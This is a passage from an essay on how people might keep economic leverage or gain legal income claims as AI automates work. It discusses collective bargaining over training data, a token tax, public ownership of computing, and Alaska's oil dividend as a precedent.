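Better AI could also undermine this approach. A system that helps a lawyer draft contracts may later draft them without her, and a firm that keeps her on will then have higher costs than its rivals. In Restrepo's model, companies automate all bottleneck work once they have enough computing power, whatever the designers intended. AI designed to help people work could therefore delay their loss of leverage, but it probably couldn't prevent it without laws that reserved some work for people. Such laws would also make everyone pay more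 for whatever people produced less efficiently.

People could also keep companies dependent on them by bargaining over the information that AI systems learn from. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form groups to negotiate how AI companies may use what they produce. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so a writer bargaining alone can expect a price close to zero. A group could demand payment or limits on use if its members kept their work where AI companies couldn't take it for free. Vincent and colleagues want governments to make clear that such groups don't break competition law.

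Withholding information from AI companies as a group works much like a union, and has a similar weakness, because it gives people leverage only while the companies need new human information. Companies already hold much of what people have published, and a group can't take that back. Companies can also train AI on the results of its own experiments, or on work they can check automatically, such as computer code. Recent news and medical records might stay valuable for longer, because a company can't get them without people who report events or agree to share their records.

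### Proposals to replace need with legal claims

Other proposals accept that institutions may stop needing people, and try to give people an income by law. One is a token tax. AI companies charge customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and the tax would add a percentage to that bill.

Irwin and colleagues argue that this tax would be easier to enforce than most taxes on automation, because the cloud companies that run AI models can measure how much the models are used. They would first check the number of tokens from outside the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model. Governments would collect the tax where people used the AI, so countries without data centers would get a share. But the tax would be hard to collect from companies that ran models on their own computers.

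The token tax would do little to keep people employed. Irwin and colleagues want to exempt sales between businesses so that the tax doesn't discourage investment. A company that replaced its accounting department with AI would therefore pay no token tax on that AI. The tax would apply mainly to people using AI services themselves, but it could still raise money for people without work.

A token tax also gives the money to the government, not to citizens, so by itself it would move the government closer to being a rentier state. Citizens would have an enforceable claim only if another law entitled each of them to a payment and they could sue when it didn't arrive.

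Public ownership raises the same problem. Restrepo suggests that governments could treat computing as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns. The United States government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but this gave individual Americans no right to a share of the company's future profits.

Alaska's oil dividend comes closer to being a claim that belongs to individuals. The state saves part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, which cut the payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 per person. A state senator and two former legislators sued, and in 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled that the state constitution protects the fund's savings but doesn't require the state to pay the dividend. Legislators have approved one every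 year since, usually for less than the old formula would provide.

Alaskans lost half of a popular payment even though they could vote and the state still needed their work, so an ordinary law may be weak protection. A constitutional right to the dividend would have been stronger. Shares that people owned themselves might be stronger still, because courts in most democracies make governments pay for property they take. Davidson's proposal to make people invest their share of AI revenue follows this logic. The investments would protect people from a single veto, but a government could still tax the returns, and people with nobody to enforce their rights could lose the shares too.

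### Why early claims might last

Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should pass token taxes while they still have an incentive to. A similar argument applies to dividends, ownership and rules that keep people in the army. In 2026, workers can still disrupt the economy, and wages provide much of governments' revenue.

The argument for passing laws while voters still have leverage depends on laws being harder to repeal than to block. Acting early would be unnecessary if voters could win the same laws later, and it wouldn't help if governments could cancel them as soon as they stopped needing people. There is evidence that real laws often fall between these extremes, where acting early matters most. Social Security created voters who defended it, and Oman kept its welfare programs long after the rebellion that prompted them. But a victory can achieve little when the other side keeps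 control of the legislature. Michigan's legislature brought back emergency managers within weeks of voters repealing the law that allowed them.

Voters may feel little urgency to demand a share of AI's income while their leverage is greatest. New graduates' unemployment hasn't jumped, most workers still have their jobs, and pay is rising slowly. If AI later puts many more people out of work, they will have a stronger reason to demand a share but less ability to insist on one. A small dividend now would cost little and give people something to defend. Legislators could also link it to AI revenue, so that it would grow if the developers' forecasts prove right and stay small otherwise.
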